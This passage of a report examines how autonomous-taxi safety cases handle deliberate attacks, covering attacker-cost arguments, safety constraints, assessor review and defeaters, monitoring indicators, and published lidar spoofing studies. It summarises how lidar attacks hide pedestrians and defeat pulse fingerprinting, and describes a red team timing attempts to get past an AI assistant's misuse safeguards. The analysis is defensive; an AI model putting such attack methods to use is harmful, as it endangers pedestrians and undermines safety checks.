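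Some risk analysts, including Ezell and colleagues, defend the ordinary method by arguing that every probability depends on the analyst's current knowledge, for attackers as for natural hazards. A developer can write down a probability for an attack. But Brown and Cox reply in a follow-up, *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), that attackers often know things defenders don't, and that no expert can produce valid probabilities for actions based on that missing knowledge. This seems right for the taxi, since an attacker can test an object at home and the developer will never see the results.

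### Bounding the harm whatever the frequency

One alternative is to limit the damage attackers can do instead of estimating how often they will attack. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender works out each defence's worst expected loss over all the probabilities consistent with what the defender knows, then chooses the defence for which that loss is smallest.

They illustrate the problem with two possible terrorist attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people if the defender has done nothing about it, and 100,000 if the defender has spent the whole budget on it. If the defender splits the budget between A and B, either attack kills 200,000. The attacker can carry out only one, and may be able to find out beforehand whether it will work. The expected deaths follow from these figures:

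| What the attacker can learn beforehand | Whole budget on B | Budget split |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each will work (choosing A if both will) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A conventional analysis predicts attack B and favors spending the whole budget on defending against it. This is the better choice only if the attacker learns nothing. Splitting the budget leads to greater losses in that case, but its worst-case loss is less than half that of spending everything on B.

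For the taxi, training the detector to ignore one published sticker would be like spending everything on B. Slowing down before every crossing is closer to splitting the budget, because it helps against many objects, including some that nobody has invented yet.

A critic could object that there is always a worse case, and that only a parked taxi carries no risk of running someone over. Koopman (2024) raises a related difficulty in a set of slides, where he multiplies a near-zero probability by a catastrophic consequence and writes the answer as "???". Brown and Cox avoid part of this problem by considering only probabilities that fit the known facts. In the taxi's safety case, the assumption about the attacker determines which probabilities are considered, so the bound is only as good as that assumption.

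### Arguing from the attacker's costs

Attackers have limited time and money, so a developer might argue that few people will bother with a difficult attack. The most complete version of this argument comes from another field. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) considers a hypothetical company whose AI assistant could help people cause large-scale harm. The company pays a red team to get past the assistant's safeguards and records how long each member takes. It then uses these times, along with an estimate of how long real attackers would persist, to calculate how much risk the assistant adds.

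This method would explain why the number of attempts to deceive the taxi changes. Suppose 1,000 people would spend an evening trying, 50 of them would spend a month, and one would spend a year. If a working object takes a month to make, the taxi's developer should expect about 50 people to make one. Once somebody publishes instructions that reduce the work to an evening, the number rises to 1,000, even though nobody has become more hostile.

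The calculation can also include deterrence. CREATE's *benefit cost analysis for counter terrorism* divides a countermeasure's benefit into deterrence, reduced vulnerability and milder consequences. A taxi company could therefore claim a benefit if its visible cameras discourage attacks. But people who are deterred leave no record, so the company would struggle to show how many there were.

The developer should base the argument on the easiest attack that achieves the attacker's goal. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) notes that designing a special sticker for a stop sign takes much more effort and expertise than putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down.

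The cost can also fall suddenly and sharply. Clymer and colleagues try to deal with this by having the red team continue after release, forecasting the risk a month ahead, and requiring the company to act before the risk crosses its limit. The month stands in for however long the company needs to act. The company would also offer rewards for reported weaknesses, and buy weaknesses on black markets if the price fell to what an amateur might pay. Most importantly, the safety case must bound the harm that would occur if the safeguards suddenly stopped working.

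A taxi company could copy much of this, but it has less control over its attackers. The hypothetical AI company can ban a suspicious user's account and update its models every 24 hours. The taxi company can't keep an attacker off the pavement, although it can stop sending taxis down that street.

### Taking all reasonable measures

According to Koopman and Widen, the main criterion in Britain is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), whereas the United States and the European Union require the absence of unreasonable risk. A developer following the British approach would list the available protections and either adopt each one or explain why it isn't practicable. This approach is attractive for dealing with deliberate interference because the developer knows far more about possible protections than about possible attackers.

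But the word "reasonably" makes the frequency of attacks matter again. Suppose a sensor guard costs $500 per taxi, lasts five years and stops every attack. Fitting it to 2,000 taxis costs $1 million. In the quiet years of the earlier example, the guard would prevent half a harmful event over its life, at a cost of $2 million per event. After the method is public, it would prevent 1,500 events at about $670 each. The company could therefore reasonably reject the guard one year but not the next.

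*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* adds that ALARP may be too strict for new technology, because it may require further work on a risk that is already acceptable. It may also be too lax, because it may leave people exposed when no practicable protection exists. If nobody knows how to defend against an object that deceives every sensor, the developer could take every reasonable measure and still leave the pedestrian in danger.

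ALARP also has a ceiling, above which a risk is intolerable whatever the cost of reducing it. This helps in principle, but the developer again needs to estimate how often attacks will occur to show that the risk is below the ceiling. The list of measures is still valuable. Slowing down before crossings, for example, adds little delay and is reasonable at almost any rate of attack, so a developer who rejects it should have a very good explanation.

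### Comparing the taxi with human drivers

In 2017 a German government ethics commission concluded that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. Engineers call this a positive risk balance. It seems fair to apply the same test to deliberate interference, because people can also dazzle a human driver or put a bag over a stop sign.

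A large safety advantage in ordinary traffic may not be enough, however. Suppose human drivers would cause 100 harmful events a year on the fleet's routes. The taxis cause one, with 0.9 from ordinary causes and 0.1 from attacks, so they are 100 times safer. After the attack method becomes public, attacks cause 300 events a year. The taxis' total rises to 300.9, about three times as many as human drivers would cause. A comparison based on the previous year's record would still show the taxis as 100 times safer.

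The comparison with human drivers is also difficult in ordinary traffic. Koopman and Widen note that new robotaxis in good weather may seem safer partly because the average human drives an older car, sometimes in snow or at twilight. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile varies by a factor of about five depending on the type of road. There is no comparable baseline for attacks that are designed to deceive software and may have no effect on a person.

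A favourable total can also hide who is being hurt. Koopman imagines automated vehicles reducing annual US road deaths from about 40,000 to 10,000, but with every victim a child on a marked crossing, hit by a speeding vehicle that has run a red light. He doubts the public would accept this, and he is surely right. Attackers could produce a milder version of this pattern by targeting a few crossings.

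Supporters of the comparison may still argue that society should accept a vehicle that saves lives overall. Koopman and Widen partly agree, since they treat a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient. The developer can also make the comparison for each attack separately, as with the bright light that may dazzle both drivers and cameras.

### Koopman and Widen's safety constraints

Koopman and Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, propose replacing the single test of net risk with a set of safety constraints. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* defines a constraint as a limit that stakeholders' requirements impose on risk or on other aspects of the system. A system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets every constraint. One constraint can be a limit on total risk, but a low total risk can't compensate for breaking another constraint.

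They also redefine risk to cover patterns of losses as well as single events. The new definition includes correlated losses and unfair concentrations of harm, and a consequence may be serious enough to matter "regardless of probability". This definition suits the fleet with one shared detector better than a sum of separate risks does.

Koopman's more recent list of constraints includes defensive driving, obeying road rules, no substantial transfer of risk to an identifiable group of road users, and conformity with safety and security standards. For the taxi, the constraints might be:

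- The taxi passes every mapped crossing at no more than 30 km/h.
- After hitting a person, the taxi does not move until it has established where the person is.
- The operator sends no more taxis into a street where one has become stuck.
- Pedestrians in each district face no more risk from the taxis than from human drivers.

Assessors can check the first three without knowing how often people attack. The second responds to an accident in which a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged the person while pulling over. The third adapts an example from Koopman and Widen, who want to prevent stuck taxis from accumulating.

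The fourth still depends on attack frequency, so constraints don't remove the problem entirely. They can also create new opportunities for attackers. If the operator always avoids a street where a taxi is stuck, a person can close the street to the whole fleet by stopping one taxi. A developer might also choose only constraints that its vehicle already meets. Koopman and Widen warn that companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to interpret definitions in the cheapest way.

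They answer that the developer must identify everyone who might suffer a loss and take account of what those people require. This would help, as long as someone other than the developer can challenge the list. They describe the definitions as the start of a discussion and leave open how the terms should relate to cybersecurity. The proposal is therefore a promising structure for the argument about deliberate interference, but the constraints still need a lot of work.

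### Theoretical limits on robustness

Researchers have also asked whether any image classifier could resist all small changes to its input. If none can, no amount of engineering would reduce the attacker's success rate to zero.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) use the geometry of high-dimensional spaces to prove that some classification problems have no fully robust solution. Half of an ordinary globe, plus everything within about 6 degrees of its edge, covers 55% of the surface. On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, the same expansion covers at least 99.6%. If a label belongs to no more than half of such a sphere, nearly every point with that label is therefore a short distance from a point with a different label.

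They prove a similar result for images. An image with n pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an n-dimensional cube. Suppose the classifier assigns a label to no more than half the cube, and the probability density of real images with that label never exceeds U. Pick one of those images at random. The probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that a change of length ε or less can make it wrong, is at least

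1 − U × exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

If the images fill the cube evenly, U is 1, and for ε = 1 the probability is at least 99.97%. A change of length 1 is tiny, since spreading it over a frame with 6 million values alters each one by about 0.0004.

Real photographs don't fill the cube evenly, since almost every point in it looks like static. Images of pedestrians probably occupy a tiny part of the cube, which makes U enormous. The formula can then give a negative number, which proves nothing. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the distribution of the data, more than the number of pixels, is the main cause of vulnerability.

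Other results also depend on their assumptions. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) describes a proof that, for simple rules combining n yes-or-no features, an attacker who can change a number of features proportional to the square root of n can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) shows that, under a standard assumption about the data, a robust classifier can be found from relatively few training examples if one exists. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) considers whether damaging inputs might exist but take too much computation to find.

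Apostol Vassilev of NIST, the American standards agency, states in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy* (2025) that AI algorithms have no information-theoretic security guarantees and that impossibility results make their security "intractable". This is too pessimistic as a conclusion about the whole taxi. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) stresses that the impossibility proofs need assumptions about the data and the classifier, and suggests that the proofs may help engineers design more stable systems.

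The theorems prove that a damaging change to the pixels exists, but they do not show that an object on the pavement could produce that change, also fool the lidar, and keep doing both for more than the 12 frames the taxi can miss at 50 km/h.

However, if their conditions hold, the same theorems apply to a taxi with extra sensors, because one can treat its cameras, lidar and fusion software as a single large classifier. A safe stop has a similar weakness, since an attacker can also try to deceive the software that decides when to stop. The developer therefore shouldn't claim that the attacker's success rate is zero, or build an argument that fails if the rate turns out to be high.

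### The argument that survives

An argument that relies on attacks having been rare fails against an attacker who adapts. A better argument assumes that a successful method will appear and relies on limiting the harm until the operator responds. The attacker's costs help to estimate how many people might use the method, the constraints specify what the taxi must do in the meantime, and the comparison with human drivers sets a minimum standard.

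The example's bad year has 300 harmful events, or about 0.8 a day. If the operator takes a month to respond, about 25 events can be expected in that time. To keep the expected number below one, the operator has to slow the fleet, correct the weakness or suspend the service within about 29 hours of the first attacks. The developer can test that response time in an exercise, whereas no one can test a forecast of how many people will become hostile next year.

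The 29 hours begin when the attacks begin, though, and the operator may not notice the object beside the crossing until a taxi hits someone. The safety case therefore also has to rely on protections that work even if the operator doesn't know about the attack, such as the 30 km/h limit at crossings, although a collision at that speed can still kill.

The limit on total harm also fails if attempts increase faster than the operator can react, for example because somebody has sold hundreds of finished objects before anyone uses one. If the developer can't rule that out, or can't show that the permanent protections alone would keep the harm acceptable, the taxi should not operate at those crossings.

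## How do assessors judge whether the argument is adequate?

A developer deciding whether its taxis should operate at a crossing has a stake in the answer, so UL 4600 requires an independent assessment as well as a self-assessment by the developer's engineers. The independent assessor's job is narrower than many readers would expect, which matters most for claims about attackers.

### The two assessments in UL 4600

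In the self-assessment, experts on the development team examine the technical substance of the safety case. They might ask, for instance, whether the track tests support the claim about pedestrians. The independent assessor mainly audits completeness and traceability, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. A complete safety case addresses everything the standard requires, and a traceable one lets a reader follow each claim to its evidence. ANSI's published summary similarly emphasizes a safety case that is "reasonably complete and well formed".

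These descriptions may not match the current rules exactly, because the FAQ is unofficial and dates from 2021. UL revised the assessment section in the 2022 edition and renamed the "self-audit" a "self-assessment".

The independent assessor may be an employee of the developer, though Koopman told Mobility Engineering Technology that he prefers an outside firm such as TÜV or Lloyd's Register. The non-profit body that publishes the standard doesn't sell assessments, but UL, a separate for-profit company, does. UL offers to interview staff, examine source code and look closely at safety processes (*SOTIF Functional Safety Automotive Brochure*, 2024), which could go well beyond an audit of completeness. But UL also offers guidance to help customers prepare for a successful assessment, and a firm that has helped with the preparation may find it harder to judge the result inadequate.

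A developer that passes receives no special certificate and need not announce the result. The assessment report describes how far the developer has met the standard's requirements without revealing what is in the safety case. When the assessor signs off, Koopman said, "the only people that know about it are the people in the room". Even if the developer announces that its taxi conforms, a pedestrian can't learn from this whether the safety case assumes attackers with $100 or $10,000.

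### Who can judge a claim about attackers?

Suppose the safety case includes the claim that 300 attacks on the taxi failed. An auditor can trace the claim to a test report and confirm that the report records 300 failed attacks. But only someone who knows how to design better attacks can judge whether those attacks were any good.

The developer's engineers know the pedestrian detector well, but they may never have tried to defeat one. In a self-assessment, they are also judging their own team's work. Such judgements have a poor record. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test by their own developers.

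The developer should therefore include someone experienced in breaking perception systems in the self-assessment, and give that person's findings to the independent assessor. Otherwise the argument could pass both assessments without anyone checking whether a competent attacker would succeed.

### Zenzic's questions for reviewers

Zenzic coordinates a group of British test sites for self-driving vehicles. Zenzic's *Safety Case Framework* (2021) is a guide for people who have to review a safety case before a trial, such as insurers, landowners and highway authorities. They may know little about the technology, so they check the safety case at a high level. They "accept" that a trial may proceed but don't certify it as safe, and the company running the trial remains responsible for the safety case.

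The guide's advice on security amounts to a series of questions:

- Does the safety case consider physical attacks as well as cyber attacks?
- Does it clearly state its exclusions, assumptions and dependencies?
- Does it list what an attacker might threaten, and explain how the company looked for threats?
- Has the company tested its security measures and included the results?
- Does the company have a plan for handling incidents and updating the security argument?

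A landowner with no knowledge of lidar could ask all of these questions. The one about exclusions is especially useful because it should expose an assumption like "sophisticated attacks on perception are outside the scope". But a company could answer yes to every question and still have run poor tests. Zenzic's guide describes three testing methods, all for cyber security: scanning for known vulnerabilities, sending malformed data, and penetration testing, in which the tester imitates a real attacker. It offers no comparable method for an object beside a crossing.

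Zenzic calls likelihood "a problematic concept for security risk" and suggests rating an attack's feasibility instead. In its example matrix, the company running the trial combines this rating with the severity of the harm to get a score from 1 to 5. Any attack with "very low" feasibility scores 1, even if the harm is "critical". An attack that involves designing the object beside the crossing could therefore score 1, while an attack that uses a finished copy could score 5, so a reviewer should check that the company rated the two separately.

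The guide is for research trials, most of which have a safety driver who can correct the vehicle's mistakes. For a vehicle without a safety driver, Zenzic recommends far more detailed security evidence and suggests that reviewers may need specialist help. The guide's questions are therefore a minimum for a commercial taxi service.

### Looking for defeaters

A reviewer can be more systematic by looking for a defeater for each step of the argument. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning that means the claim might be false even if the evidence is sound.

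In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) make the search for defeaters a documented part of the safety case. Their method requires the developer to answer each defeater by showing that it is mistaken or by changing the vehicle or the argument. Because some doubt always remains, the developer may also accept a doubt after examining it. They call a case "indefeasible" when no credible doubt remains that would change its conclusion.

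*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to the claim that monitoring detects all novel cyber attacks within a day. The taxi's operator makes a similar claim when it promises to act within 29 hours of the first attack. The defeater for the operator's claim is an attack that nobody notices until a taxi hits someone. The developer can't rule out such an attack, so it must either add permanent protections or openly accept the remaining risk.

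Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest that a separate team could write a "countercase", which argues that the main claim is false. The team would need only one strong defeater to succeed, and they compare this with security, where an attacker needs only one vulnerability. A red team that has already attacked the taxi would be well placed to write the countercase. However, a team working entirely on its own may raise objections unrelated to the developer's argument.

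It is also hard to know when to stop looking for defeaters. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real safety cases and similar arguments. Twelve had used defeaters and generally found them valuable, but some pointed out that there is no rule for deciding when the search is complete. For deliberate interference, the assumption about attackers suggests a minimum length for the search. If they are assumed to have three months to find a weakness in the taxi, an afternoon spent looking for defeaters is too short.

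### Expressing confidence in a claim

Evidence can agree with a claim without giving much reason to believe it. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. One measure they discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where e is the evidence and c the claim. The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that would be equally likely either way, and negative for evidence against the claim.

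The assessor then has to combine confidence in the smaller claims. If the top claim depends on all of them being true, and they are independent, the assessor can multiply the confidence levels. Ten claims at 95% each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A more cautious method is to add up the doubts. Ten doubts of 5% total 50%, so confidence in the top claim might be as low as 50%. The cautious figure suits attacks better, because a single leaked copy of the detector's software could make several claims false at once.

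These numbers are less exact than they look. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly prefer ratings of low, medium and high, and cite a study by Graydon and Holloway that got implausible results from all 12 of the numerical methods it examined. Thirteen of the practitioners Diemert and colleagues interviewed had a negative opinion of numerical methods, and only two had used one on a real system. Some also found the results hard to interpret. It may be unclear, for example, whether a result of 0.82 is high enough to put a taxi on the road. Assurance 2.0 leaves such thresholds to the people making the decision.

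Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), assess confidence from four perspectives: logical soundness, probability, the search for defeaters, and residual risks. Their *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) proposes a numerical method that accounts for how independent and diverse the smaller claims are. This addresses a weakness of simple multiplication, but someone still has to judge how independent the claims are when an attacker is looking for one method that defeats them all.

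### A review of a spoofing claim

In a hypothetical safety case, the developer claims that an autonomous taxi resists lidar spoofing by the assumed attackers, and that false laser pulses cause emergency braking in fewer than 1% of attempts. The developer made 300 attempts with six patterns of laser pulses, 60 on a test track and 240 in simulation, and the taxi never braked. The safety case also cites a certificate of conformity with ISO/SAE 21434.

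An audit of completeness would probably find little wrong with this safety case. It includes an assumption about the attacker, its claim is linked to a test report, and 300 independent failed attacks do support an upper bound of 1% on the success rate at 95% confidence. A reviewer who knows about attacks should find more wrong with it.

The developer has copied the attacker assumption from the claim about pedestrians, so it describes three people with $10,000 and three months who want a taxi to hit someone at a crossing. The testers spent two days with a $2,000 laser. Their results are weak evidence of what the assumed attackers could do with far more time and money. The assumption also gives the attackers the wrong goal. Someone who wants the taxi to brake needs no pedestrian or crossing, and could choose a fast road with a lorry behind the taxi.

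Assessors check whether the tests are independent. The developer made 50 attempts with each of the six patterns. If a pattern either always works or never does, the developer has six independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 39%. There may be fewer than six independent trials, because the engineers who designed the lidar's defence also chose the patterns and may have overlooked the same weakness each time.

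To show that the simulator is accurate, the developer repeated the 60 track attempts in it, and the vehicle again never braked. A simulator that could never produce a phantom object would have given the same 60 results. The evidence is equally likely whether or not the simulator is accurate, so its weight is (1 − 1) / (1 + 1), or zero. The reviewer should ask the developer to switch off the lidar's defence, find an attack that works on the track, and check whether it also works in the simulator.

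The track runs are also limited, because the developer did them in dry weather at 30 km/h, while the taxi drives at up to 50 km/h and sometimes in rain. Zenzic warns that a simulation that is realistic in dry weather may not be in rain, so the simulated attempts can't simply replace the missing track runs.

**Untreated defeaters.** The reviewer finds three that the safety case doesn't answer.

| Defeater | Kind | What would answer it |
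|---|---|---|
| Researchers have created a phantom in the same model of lidar | Rebutting | Repeating their attack on the taxi without success |
| The tests used last year's lidar software | Undermining | New tests, or an analysis showing that the changes don't affect how the lidar handles false pulses |
| The pulses may have hidden a real car without causing any braking | Undercutting | A count of missed objects in the same runs |

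An auditor who checks traceability should notice that the test report covers an older version of the software than the one in the taxi. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a similar case, in which engineers had checked a testing tool against the previous version of a system. The requirements had changed slightly since then, so Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence has no value until somebody shows that the changes don't matter.

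The reviewer should reject the claim as written, but the tests do support the narrower claim that, at 30 km/h on a dry track, six patterns of laser pulses failed to cause emergency braking in 60 runs with last year's software. If the developer can't support anything stronger, it has to assume in the safety case that some phantoms will make the taxi brake, and argue that the taxi can do so without causing a crash.

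### Common faults

The certificate in the spoofing example illustrates one of the most tempting faults, treating compliance with another standard as proof. The certificate covers the company's process, not the lidar. Zenzic says a safety case should back each statement of compliance with an argument and evidence. However, it also lists certification under UN Regulation 155 as one way to sign off a vehicle's security in a trial, and a hurried reviewer might accept the certificate without checking further.

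Checklists can cause a similar problem. Nine of the practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study had used them, many based on a standard such as UL 4600, and often just to check that the safety case addressed each topic. This is a good way to discover that a developer has forgotten about jamming, but it won't reveal that the developer tested jamming badly or identify attacks invented since the checklist was written.

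A developer can also make a safety case look stronger by counting defeaters. One method expresses confidence as the number of resolved defeaters out of the total, so a case could score 39 out of 40 even if the unresolved defeater is the object beside the crossing. Some practitioners told Diemert and colleagues that an ordinary claim can often be reworded as a defeater, which raises the count without adding real scrutiny. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records make it easier to game an audit. They propose a standard form that records, among other things, who raised each defeater, what expertise that person had, why the developer dismissed it or considered it resolved, and what risk remains.

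Selective reporting is harder to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that "passed N tests" means very little if failures aren't counted, since almost any system will pass N tests eventually. If a red team reports 300 failed attacks on the taxi, the reviewer should ask how many others succeeded and what the developer did about them.

### How reliably do reviewers find faults?

There appears to be little published evidence on how assessors judge whether an argument is adequate. All 19 practitioners in Diemert and colleagues' study relied on some form of review, but one thought people trusted peer review too much. Another participant's team had written a safety case for every release of its product. When the team first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had not seen before, about 12 of which were difficult to fix.

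This suggests that ordinary review can miss many problems, but the evidence is one person's recollection, and nobody knows how many the team still missed. The study also provides little evidence about claims involving attackers. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and only four had prepared a case mainly about security.

Much better evidence would come from an experiment that planted known faults in a safety case and counted how many the reviewers found. *CoDefeater* (2024) tests how well language models find defeaters in two case studies. This work may lead to useful tools, but it doesn't measure how well human reviewers do. Gohar and colleagues based their form on a review of 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but they left user studies to future work, so it isn't clear whether the form helps reviewers find more faults. Without better results,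 a developer should not use an assessor's signature as evidence that the taxi resists attack.

### Confidentiality and outside scrutiny

Developers have good reasons to keep a safety case private. A complete one would describe the taxi's weakest points, including attacks that nearly worked, and could save an attacker months of effort. It also contains trade secrets. Engineers may be more candid about their doubts if they don't expect competitors and lawyers to read the document.

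But pedestrians bear much of the risk and have no say in who assesses it. If the assessor is an employee and the report omits the contents of the safety case, people outside the company cannot find a fault that everyone inside has missed. Secrecy also makes the reviews harder to study. Diemert and colleagues explain that researchers struggle to obtain complete safety cases because companies don't want to publish their intellectual property and residual risks.

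One compromise is a public version of the safety case. For British trials on public roads, Zenzic describes a short document in plain English that explains the trial and reassures people that the company has taken reasonable steps to make it safe. The suggested contents include the vehicle, the test area and compliance with standards, but not residual risks or test results. This document may help local residents, but it is a poor basis for scrutiny because it is written to reassure people.

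A developer could publish considerably more without helping attackers much. In the spoofing example, it could disclose the claim, the number of patterns, the split between track and simulation, the software version and the assessor's qualifications. Any competent outsider would then see that the claim of 1% was too strong. The developer could keep the pulse patterns and the details of any near misses secret.

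The attacker assumption is harder to publish, because an attacker who reads a stated limit of $10,000 learns that spending $20,000 might work. The developer could show it to outside specialists under a confidentiality agreement and let them publish their opinions. The agreement would have to let them publish unfavourable opinions too, or the public would hear only from specialists who approved.

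## How is a safety case kept current as new attacks are published?

An assessor judges a safety case for one version of the taxi's software and the attacks known at the time. The developer will soon change the software, and researchers will publish more attacks, so UL 4600 requires the developer to maintain the safety case for as long as the taxis are in service.

### The lifecycle rules in UL 4600

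UL's scope text covers the vehicle's whole life, including field data, maintenance, software updates and retirement. It also covers changes in the vehicle's surroundings, such as new types of object, which would include a new device for blinding lidars.

The developer watches for such changes mainly through SPIs. An SPI tests a claim by comparing a measurement with a threshold. For example, the developer might claim that the taxi rarely brakes hard for objects that don't exist, and set a threshold of two such events per 100,000 km. A third within that distance would show that the claim no longer holds.

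Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, list the parts of UL 4600 that refer to SPIs. Several of them matter for deliberate interference:

- Chapter 16 requires SPIs in the safety case and covers how the developer collects violations and uses them to improve the vehicle.
- A note in chapter 16 rules out relying only on lagging indicators, which count events such as collisions after they happen. The developer also needs leading indicators, which give a warning before anyone is hurt.
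- Clause 14.6.2 requires the developer to mitigate the risks of software updates and to consider whether an update calls for different SPIs.
- A note to clause 9.1.4 requires a record of which configuration produced each set of SPI data. Without it, a year of good results from an old detector could pass as evidence about a new one.
- Prompt element 5.4.3.2 requires SPIs where the evidence concerns something difficult to reproduce. The behaviour of real attackers surely qualifies.

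Ratiu and colleagues also point out that crossing the threshold shows the claim is false, but the claim can be false even if the measurement never crosses it.

The standard also changes, but developers get a transition period for a new edition that they don't get for a new attack. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, they may use an older edition for a reasonable period and still claim conformance.

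### Why accident counts miss untried attacks

Suppose the developer's only SPI for interference is the number of collisions it causes, with a threshold of one a year. A researcher then publishes a method that would hide a pedestrian from the taxi every time. The count stays at zero until somebody uses the method, so the developer could not learn from this SPI that the method works until the taxi had injured a pedestrian.

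The count may be wrong even then. If the attacker removes the object before investigators arrive, the developer might record the collision as an ordinary failure to detect a pedestrian.

Accident counts are still useful for checking other indicators. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing what the leading indicators predicted with what the lagging ones later show, and adjusting the leading ones if they were wrong.

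### Sensor disagreement as an earlier warning

An attack that deceives one sensor often leaves another working, so the developer can count unexplained disagreements between them. For illustration, suppose the fleet makes 100,000 approaches a day to 500 crossings. In 1 approach in 10,000, the camera and lidar disagree about a pedestrian for more than half a second, for no reason engineers can find. That is 10 disagreements a day across the fleet, or an average of 0.02 per crossing.

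Someone then leaves an object beside one crossing, where it hides pedestrians from the camera, and the disagreements there rise to 10 a day. The fleet's total only doubles, which might look like bad weather, but the count at that crossing has risen 500-fold. The developer should therefore set the threshold for each crossing. An alarm triggered by three disagreements in a day at any one crossing would go off by chance about once in four years, if ordinary disagreements are independent. The object would trigger it in about seven hours, well within the 29 hours the operator has to respond.

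Low sun or an overhanging tree could make the sensors disagree repeatedly at the same place, so some crossings would need a higher threshold. An object that deceives both sensors is a more serious problem, because it causes no disagreement.

*D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison to protect a vehicle's estimate of its own position. False laser returns can mislead software that finds the position from lidar scans. The defence compares the software's result with dead reckoning, which estimates movement from inertial sensors, and the paper reports that this detects the attacks accurately. A developer could use the difference between the two estimates as an SPI.

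Unexpected activations of the taxi's fail-safes are another leading indicator. But none of these measurements detects an attack that exists only in a research paper. To cover such attacks, the developer could measure its own work, for example against a 14-day limit for deciding whether a newly published attack applies to the taxi.

Ratiu and colleagues propose eight "meta-SPIs" to check whether the SPIs themselves work. One flags any loss that occurred without an earlier warning from a lower-level SPI. Another flags new violations that arrive before engineers have finished analysing the previous ones, which could happen if someone set off alarms across a city to overwhelm the engineers. The researchers call the set a starting point and had not yet validated it when they wrote the paper.

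### Tests of nine lidars

Lidar spoofing shows how quickly the evidence in a safety case can go out of date. An attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor so that the sensor times one of these instead of the reflection of its own pulse. To make a phantom car appear, the attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres.

Many newer lidars make this prediction much harder. Some use timing randomisation, which varies the interval between pulses. Others use pulse fingerprinting, which gives the outgoing pulses a pattern that the sensor looks for in the returning pulses. Manufacturers added both features to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and any protection against attackers is a side effect.

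Most earlier researchers had tested only one lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. They assumed that an attacker could inject only about 200 false points, but could arrange them in any shape. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues tested these assumptions on nine lidars, three first-generation and six newer, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2024). They also evaluated five object detector designs, and trained versions of one design on five datasets.

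With better optics and electronics, the team injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, enough to make a complete car appear close in front of the vehicle. Some software defences had relied on attackers being unable to do this. But the VLP-16 was the only one of the seven lidars in the main injection tests on which the team could draw a chosen shape, so the earlier attacks threatened far fewer vehicles than earlier researchers had thought.

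Hiding real objects was easier. The team fired pulses faster than the lidar fires its own, which replaced real distances with random ones and turned an object into scattered points. This high-frequency attack requires no prediction, so timing randomisation doesn't prevent it. In a driving simulation at 40 km/h, the attack hid a stationary car from the approaching vehicle. With the Helios, a newer lidar that uses timing randomisation, the vehicle crashed in all ten trials whenever the attack began at least 17 metres away, but it never crashed with the XT32, which uses fingerprinting.

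A developer reading these results in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that fingerprinting was a strong defence against hidden objects. The attack also affected only 28 points on the Ouster OS1-32, but that result deserved less trust. The number was low because the team had no laser diode of the right wavelength, and somebody could start selling one.

The physical tests used distances of up to 10 metres and didn't target a moving vehicle. The team also couldn't test the lidars on Waymo's taxis because those lidars are not on sale.

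### The attack at 60 km/h

A year later, at the same conference, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* that distance and speed hindered spoofing less than it had seemed. Their roadside system finds the lidar with an infrared camera and uses a motor to keep a laser aimed at it from up to 110 metres away. At 60 km/h, the high-frequency attack hid a pedestrian from a lidar without fingerprinting at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres from the person.

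The researchers also found a way around fingerprinting. Very frequent pulses sometimes match the fingerprint by chance, but firing them continuously overheats the laser. The new version of the attack pauses the laser while the lidar is scanning elsewhere, so it can fire faster when the lidar scans the target area. In a stationary test, it removed 96% of the points from the XT32, which had prevented every simulated crash in the earlier study.

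The driving test against fingerprinting used another lidar, the Hesai AT128. Its results need careful interpretation because the detector often missed the pedestrian without any attack. The table compares the attack's reported success rate at 60 km/h with the miss rate in ordinary runs, which is calculated from the reported detection rate.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Hidden during the attack | Missed without an attack |
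|---|---|---|
| 50–60 m | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 30% |
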